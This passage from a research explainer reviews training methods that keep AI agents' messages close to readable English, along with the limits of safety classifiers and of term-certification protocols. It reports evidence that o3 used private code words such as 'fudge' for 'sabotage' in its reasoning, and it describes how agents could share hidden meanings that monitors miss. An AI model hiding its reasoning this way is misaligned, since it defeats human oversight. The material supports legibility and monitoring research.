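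Finally, an operator could make the filter less strict, but more harmful messages would get through. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four classifiers, each set to flag only 1% of ordinary conversations. At that setting, Llama Guard 3 caught 15% of 647 harmful requests in their mildest wording, compared with 94% in their bluntest. A less strict filter may still treat wordings unequally. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged African American English more often than Standard American English at almost every threshold.

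Published error rates also don't reliably predict how a filter will treat a particular group of agents. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 safety classifiers and finds that the ShieldGemma models block large amounts of safe content, but ShieldGemma made no mistakes on the harmless prompts with suspicious words in *Safety Reconstructed*. An operator would need to measure false positives on the agents' own messages and keep a fixed set of ordinary English messages for comparison as the agents' wording changes.

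## Which training methods keep messages close to natural language?

The method that worked best with human readers uses the reward only to choose between sentences from a fixed language model, so training can't change how that model writes. Other methods score the English itself, keep human examples in training, return the agents to an earlier state, or use one listener for several tasks. All have reduced drift in experiments, mostly with small networks, but none rules out agents giving ordinary sentences private meanings.

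### Scoring the form and meaning of a message

Lee and colleagues used their translation game to test what happens when the reward also depends on the English in the middle. Both agents had first learned to translate from talks, and the game then used captions of photographs. To the plain reward, which depended only on the German, some versions added

β<sub>LM</sub> × log p<sub>LM</sub>(m),

where p<sub>LM</sub>(m) is the probability of the English message m under a separate language model. Others added β<sub>G</sub> × log p<sub>G</sub>(photograph | m), where p<sub>G</sub> comes from a model that matches captions to photographs. The agents themselves never saw the photographs.

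The table gives averages over three runs that used a language model trained on Wikipedia. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation.

| Training after the first translation lessons | German BLEU (the task) | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Second agent only | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Both agents, plain reward | 24.5 | 12.4 |
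| Plain reward and photographs | 26.2 | 14.2 |
| Plain reward and language model | 26.9 | 21.6 |
| Plain reward and both additions | 27.9 | 23.7 |

With the plain reward, the German improved by 8 points while the English lost more than half its score. Adding the language model restored much of the English score, but its inputs include neither the French nor the photograph, so it scores a false sentence as highly as a true one if both are equally likely English. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the agent with the plain reward began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and kept repeating the last word. With the language model, it wrote about "a old man in a jacket", which reads better but leaves out the colour. With the photographs as well, it described the jacket as black.

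Word counts from a second set of texts show the same pattern. When the human translation contained an article or similar word, the agent with the plain reward also used it 57% of the time. With the language model, this rose to 72%, but the figure for nouns barely changed, from 38% to 39%, and the figure for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding photographs raised the figures to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives.

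In one model, the agents came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", although nothing in their training data connected the two words. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps with the plain reward. Adding a language model made them less common but did not eliminate them, because a sentence with the wrong noun can still be good English. They saw no such swaps when the reward also depended on the photographs.

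A KL penalty differs from this language-model reward in two ways. It compares each message with the messages the reference model would produce in the same situation, so a penalty based on the pretrained translator would discourage "punk" in a caption about a child. It also favours variety, because −KL(π‖π0) equals the average log π0(m) plus the entropy of the agent's messages, which measures how much they vary. The language-model reward has only a term like log π0(m), which is highest for the most common sentences. This may be why Lee and colleagues' agents overused frequent words and quotation marks, even though training included a separate bonus for variety.

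The benefit of the photographs is less certain than that of the language model. Across four language models, adding photographs raised the BLEU score of the English by 1.1 to 2.0 points, but scores for the same method often varied by more than 1 point between runs. Lee and colleagues found the gains statistically significant, but they compared sentences from one run of each method, which doesn't account for that variation. Replacing the Wikipedia language model with one trained on captions added 3.4 points, more than the photographs did. The study included no human readers.

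### Keeping human examples in training

Lewis and colleagues protected their negotiators' English partly by interspersing bargaining updates with training on human dialogues. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) called this kind of mixture supervised self-play and compared different ways of ordering the two kinds of training. In one game, the speaker named an object's six properties in an artificial language. In another, it described a photograph in English, and the listener chose among ten photographs. They tested how well the trained listener understood a speaker of the target language.

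The agents learned best when all the human examples came before any self-play. A small version of the first game, with ten words for ten values, shows why. When the agents first learned some of the words from examples, they gave the remaining words sensible meanings during self-play. Agents that began with self-play already had a complete private code by the time they saw the examples, which then corrected only the words they covered and left different words with the same meaning.

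In the photograph game, however, training on human examples and then on self-play alone did much worse than any schedule that alternated between the two. Self-play usually lowered the listener's score with English, and the next stretch of examples raised it again, to a slightly higher level over time. The alternating schedules had similar results. These tests measured how well the listener understood English, so they are only indirect evidence about what the speaker wrote.

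Lazaridou and colleagues tested with people a speaker of this kind that was trained on captioning and the cartoon game at the same time. Raising the weight on captioning from 0.1 to 1 made its sentences more fluent, improving its structural score from −18.1 to −10.7. Human success stayed about the same, at 71% and 69%, below the 78% for a speaker trained only on captioning.

In the translation game, the weight on human examples, α, set up a trade-off between the two languages:

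total loss = task loss + α × loss on human examples.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* reports that the English drifted when α was 0.1. Values of 1 and 5 prevented this drift, but the final German scores were 0.9 and 3.6 BLEU, respectively, below those of the best method in the comparison.

Even a fairly high α may not prevent drift in a long training run. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that the speaker's English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and that a larger α only delayed this. The human examples came from talks, while the game used captions. Around the time of the collapse, the two parts of the loss began pushing the speaker's weights in opposite directions. Human examples may therefore need to resemble the task, although the timing alone doesn't prove that this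 conflict caused the collapse.

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that move around a simulated world. In one task, the agents hunt prey on a grid while a program describes what each can see, using words such as "North" and "Center". The agents learn to write these descriptions as messages while learning to hunt. Across several tasks, they outperformed agents that invented their own signals, and they worked better with new partners. But their language is tiny and a program can supply a correct sentence for every situation, so the experiment is weak evidence about drift in full English.

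### Choosing among a fixed model's sentences

Lazaridou and colleagues built their best speakers by training a network to write captions and then freezing it, so that the reward could not change how it wrote. For each target picture, this network sampled 20 captions, and a second network, called a reranker, learned from the reward which one to send. The captioner received only the target, but the reranker also received the other picture, so it could select a caption that distinguished the two.

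Lazaridou and colleagues tried two ways of reranking captions. The first scores how well each caption suits the pair of pictures. The second estimates how likely a listener would be to pick the target after reading the caption, then multiplies this by the caption's probability under the captioner. They call the second a "noisy channel" reranker because of its use of Bayes' rule, although nothing in their game damages the messages.

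The table shows results on the difficult pairs, with 400 human judgements for each speaker.

| Speaker | Its own listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner alone, most probable caption | 77% | 78% |
| Reward training with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning and the game together | 94% | 71% |
| Reranker that scores captions against the pictures | 92% | 81% |
| Reranker that models the listener | 83% | 86% |
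| Human caption, chosen at random | 74% | 81% |
| Human caption, chosen for little overlap with the other picture's | 73% | 87% |

The reranker that models the listener came within a point of a simple rule that picked the human caption that overlapped least with the other picture's. It was the only trained speaker in the table that did significantly better with people than the captioner alone. Rerankers that chose among human captions instead of the captioner's drafts scored higher still, at 93% for the first design and 88% for the second. When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the adapting listener with a frozen one, people's success rose from 81% to 86% with the first reranker and from 86% to 87% with the second.

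Reranking also puts a hard limit on how far the wording can move, which follows from a short calculation. The speaker can send a message only if it is among the 20 drafts, and the chance of this is at most 20 times the captioner's probability of writing it:

π(m) ≤ 20·π0(m).

If the captioner writes "camping camping" once in 10,000 drafts, the speaker can send it at most 20 times as often, or once in 500 rounds, however high the reward. The speaker's KL divergence from the captioner can never exceed log 20, or about 3, whereas an ordinary KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit.

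Reranking can only select a useful message if the captioner drafts one. If the captioner mentions the deciding detail in 1% of its drafts, a set of 20 drafts will include it only 18% of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to work poorly with general language models whose drafts don't fit the situation. A current model that can look at both pictures before it writes might do better, but they had no such model to test. Reranking also doesn't stop meanings from drifting. In their earlier test with human captions, agents still developed private interpretations once training on the reward could change how they processed the pictures.

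### Returning to an earlier version

Seeded iterated learning takes its idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. It starts with a pretrained speaker and listener, the first students, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker describe many examples, always choosing its most probable words, and train the student speaker to imitate the results.
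4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to do the task with it.

The imitation step is short, so the student should learn regular habits before it can memorise oddities. Building the examples from the teacher's most probable words may help too. If a teacher calls a hat "hat" 60% of the time and "tent" 40%, its examples will all use "hat", and the student will learn the English word. But if the teacher trains for too long and "tent" reaches 60%, the examples will all use "tent". Results from a Lewis game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* are consistent with this explanation. A moderate amount of teacher training worked best, because too little kept interrupting progress and too much produced teachers that had already drifted.

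In the translation game, training on the task alone raised the German BLEU score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and kept the English score at about its starting level. Freezing the speaker also preserved the English but raised the German score by only 5.3. The students' sentences were usually more probable under a language model than their teachers', which suggests that imitation filtered out some odd wording, but a test that matched the messages to photographs showed no gain in meaning.

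The protection lasted only while the procedure continued, because it suppressed the drift without removing the incentive for it. When the researchers stopped the procedure after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with ordinary training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving.

Seeded iterated learning also never goes back to human text. Lu and colleagues found that its speakers gave human translations a lower probability than speakers that had continued to train on human examples. They therefore trained the teachers on both the task and the human examples, while the students still imitated the teachers. This combination avoided the late collapse and ended with the highest English BLEU of the methods they compared. It modelled human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning, but not as well as direct training on human examples. Training was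 unstable when they instead mixed the human examples into the students' training data.

Elastic Reset, from *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023), periodically moves the model back toward its original weights. During training, it keeps a running average of the model's weights. At intervals, it replaces the current model with this average and restarts the average from the original weights. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, for example, the original weights still make up 37% of it after 100 steps. Each reset therefore undoes some of the drift while keeping part of what the model has learned, without changing the reward.

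Noukhovitch and colleagues reported that their method balanced reward and drift better than earlier methods did, both in the translation game and in a task of writing positive film reviews. They also applied their method to a question-answering chatbot with 7 billion parameters, far larger than the translation agents. No second agent was learning alongside the chatbot, so that test did not cover drift in which two agents gradually swap meanings.

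### Making one listener serve several tasks

A word is harder to redefine if the listener needs it for more than one purpose. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, proved a version of this for a very simple game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes one of the two buttons. Pushing red earns a reward after a triangle, and pushing blue earns one after a square.

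This is the game of "hat" and "tent" again, with s and l now the probabilities that the instructor and the executor use the commands in their English sense. Training by small steps changes s at a rate proportional to l − ½, and l at a rate proportional to s − ½. Adding the two shows that the quantity

s + l − 1

grows in proportion to itself. If it starts above zero, both agents end up using English. If it starts below zero, they end up with the meanings swapped. An executor that is right 70% of the time will therefore drift if its instructor is right only 20% of the time.

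A second game, with its own instructor but the same executor, reverses the buttons so that a triangle calls for blue. The proof assumes that both instructors start with the same habits. If each says "push red" for a triangle 20% of the time and "push blue" for a square 20% of the time, the first instructor is right 20% of the time and the second 80%. Their effects on the executor cancel out at the start, so its interpretation doesn't change. Because the executor favours English, both instructors then learn to use the commands correctly, which strengthens the executor's English. Any executor that starts out following the English meaning more than 50% of the time will therefore keep it.

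The result depends on that cancellation. If the instructors instead start at 35% and 45%, the same equations predict that an executor starting at 60% will drift. Jacob and colleagues also note that each of their agents has a single adjustable number, and they leave more realistic agents for future work.

Jacob and colleagues ran their experiment in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and an executor controls the army. Both agents first imitated human players. The instructor could choose only among 500 common human orders, so its sentences stayed grammatical and only their meanings could drift. The researchers then trained some pairs to win the original game. They trained another executor on three versions of the game in which the units had different strengths, with a separate instructor for each version.

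To test for private meanings, the executors were paired with instructors they had not trained with. The executor with three versions played three times as many games in total, so the fairer comparison is in the middle column, where the other executor trained three times as long.

| Instructor in the test | One version | One version, three times as long | Three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executor's own partner | 65.7% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
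| One that imitates people | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| From new version D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| From new version E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| From new version F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

With equal practice, the executor trained on a single version won more often with its own partner, but its win rate with unfamiliar instructors was 1.5 to 4.2 points lower. Training on several tasks therefore helps modestly. The single-version executor's advantage with its own partner may come partly from playing more of the original game.

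The executors also sometimes built the wrong unit. For each unit, Jacob and colleagues calculated the proportion of orders for which the executor built a different one, then summed these proportions. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one version and 1.98 for the executor trained on three. Orders for a "swordman" were especially likely to produce a different unit, which they attribute to the spearman being slightly stronger. An executor could win more games by misreading the order, so training for reward changed the word's meaning.

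### Newer methods and larger models

Researchers have retested only parts of this work on recent language models. KL penalties are common, and Turkcan used one for messages between copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate its own successful negotiations, and people could still bargain with it. Their method resembles the imitation step of seeded iterated learning. Nobody seems to have published tests of the full seeded method, or of Jacob and colleagues' shared executor, with pairs of current models that adapt to each other.

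DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simpler method for keeping reasoning text close to natural language. Besides the reward for correct answers, the model receives a second reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that belong to the target language. If 90 out of 100 words are English, the second reward is 0.9. DeepSeek found that this slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. The second reward only discourages language mixing, so repeated words like "camping camping" and misused words like "punk" for "child" would still receive full reward.

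In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (February 2026), Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues cite evidence that OpenAI's o3 consistently used words such as "fudge" for "sabotage" in its reasoning. They propose a protocol that tests words one at a time. Two agents look at the same events and state whether a term applies, doesn't apply or is undecided, and a public ledger records their answers. The protocol certifies the term if the agents rarely contradict each other. The agents then use only certified terms to make important decisions.

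To reduce the chance that a term passes by luck, the protocol compares the upper end of a confidence interval for the term's contradiction rate with a set limit. At 95% confidence and a limit of 6%, a term with no contradictions needs at least 43 comparisons to pass. Later checks remove terms that agents have come to use differently. In a simulation, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6% after one agent's usage changed, then returned to about 2% after a new check removed the affected term.

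Schoenegger and colleagues tried the protocol on two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they had trained to apply different content moderation standards. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, a cut of 51%. But only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, so the agents lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", most of the words a moderator needs. The size of the cut is also very uncertain, because the final test used two terms and 50 events. That allows at most 100 comparisons, of which 2.6% is at most two disagreements.

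The larger cuts in the simulations, 72% to 96%, involve the same trade-off. When the simulated agents had unrelated policies, the protocol certified no terms in 95 of 100 runs.

Two agents can also agree with each other while using words in ways that people would misunderstand. If both agents had swapped "hat" and "tent", they would never contradict each other, and both words would pass. A person who read the ledger could notice that the agents applied "hat" to pictures of tents, but could not tell from the certificate alone. The protocol would test legibility to people if one of the two parties were a person, but this would require many human judgements. It would still test only single words, so agents could agree on "high" and "risk" and mean different things by "high-risk". The protocol also assumes that the agents answer honestly.

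### What lost messages would do to these methods

No published test seems to combine any of these methods with a channel that loses messages, so the predictions below are inferences from how each method works. Suppose a filter silently blocks 30% of messages at random, and the task reward is 0 whenever it blocks one.

Human examples and rewards for good English should then gain influence relative to the task. The task's average effect on the speaker shrinks to 70% of its unfiltered size, but the training program can score the English before the filter acts, and the human examples never pass through the channel. For a speaker that also trains on human examples, this resembles raising α by about 43% (a factor of 1/0.7). Judging by Lu and colleagues' results, this might postpone a collapse without preventing it. If the program instead set the whole reward to 0 whenever the filter blocked a message,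 the average reward for good English would shrink too, and its influence relative to the task would stay the same.

Reranking 20 drafts can make a message at most 20 times as likely as it is under the captioner, whatever the channel does. If the channel erases single words, the reranker can favour a draft that mentions both the hat and the ball, but it can send "hat hat hat" only if the captioner writes it. In the earlier example, a filter that reacts to wording raised an odd wording from 1% of messages to over 99% when the KL penalty was weak. With 20 drafts, the same wording could reach at most 18%.

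Seeded iterated learning would probably slow down, because the teachers would learn less in the same number of steps. Silent blocks would also make the teachers' changes more erratic. Choosing the most probable words would keep small accidental changes out of the students' training examples, but a change that became a teacher's usual wording would pass to the next generation. Elastic Reset should work better against such changes, since every reset draws on the original weights. Students also need to learn from messages as the teacher wrote them. If the program collected the examples after a filter that depends on wording, the students would imitate only the messages that got through.

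Blocking messages regardless of their wording wouldn't change which agents drift in the game with the triangle and the square, just as it wouldn't in the game of "hat" and "tent". A shared listener is less effective at preventing drift when the filter reacts to wording. Sharing a listener across several tasks discourages changes to a word that help in only one task, but if the filter often blocks "push red" in every task, all the instructors have the same reason to avoid that phrase.

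An auditor can certify terms without using the channel, so blocking doesn't have to affect the tests. If both agents' answers had to pass through the filter separately, both would arrive for only 49% of events, and the 43 comparisons would take about 88 events instead of 43.
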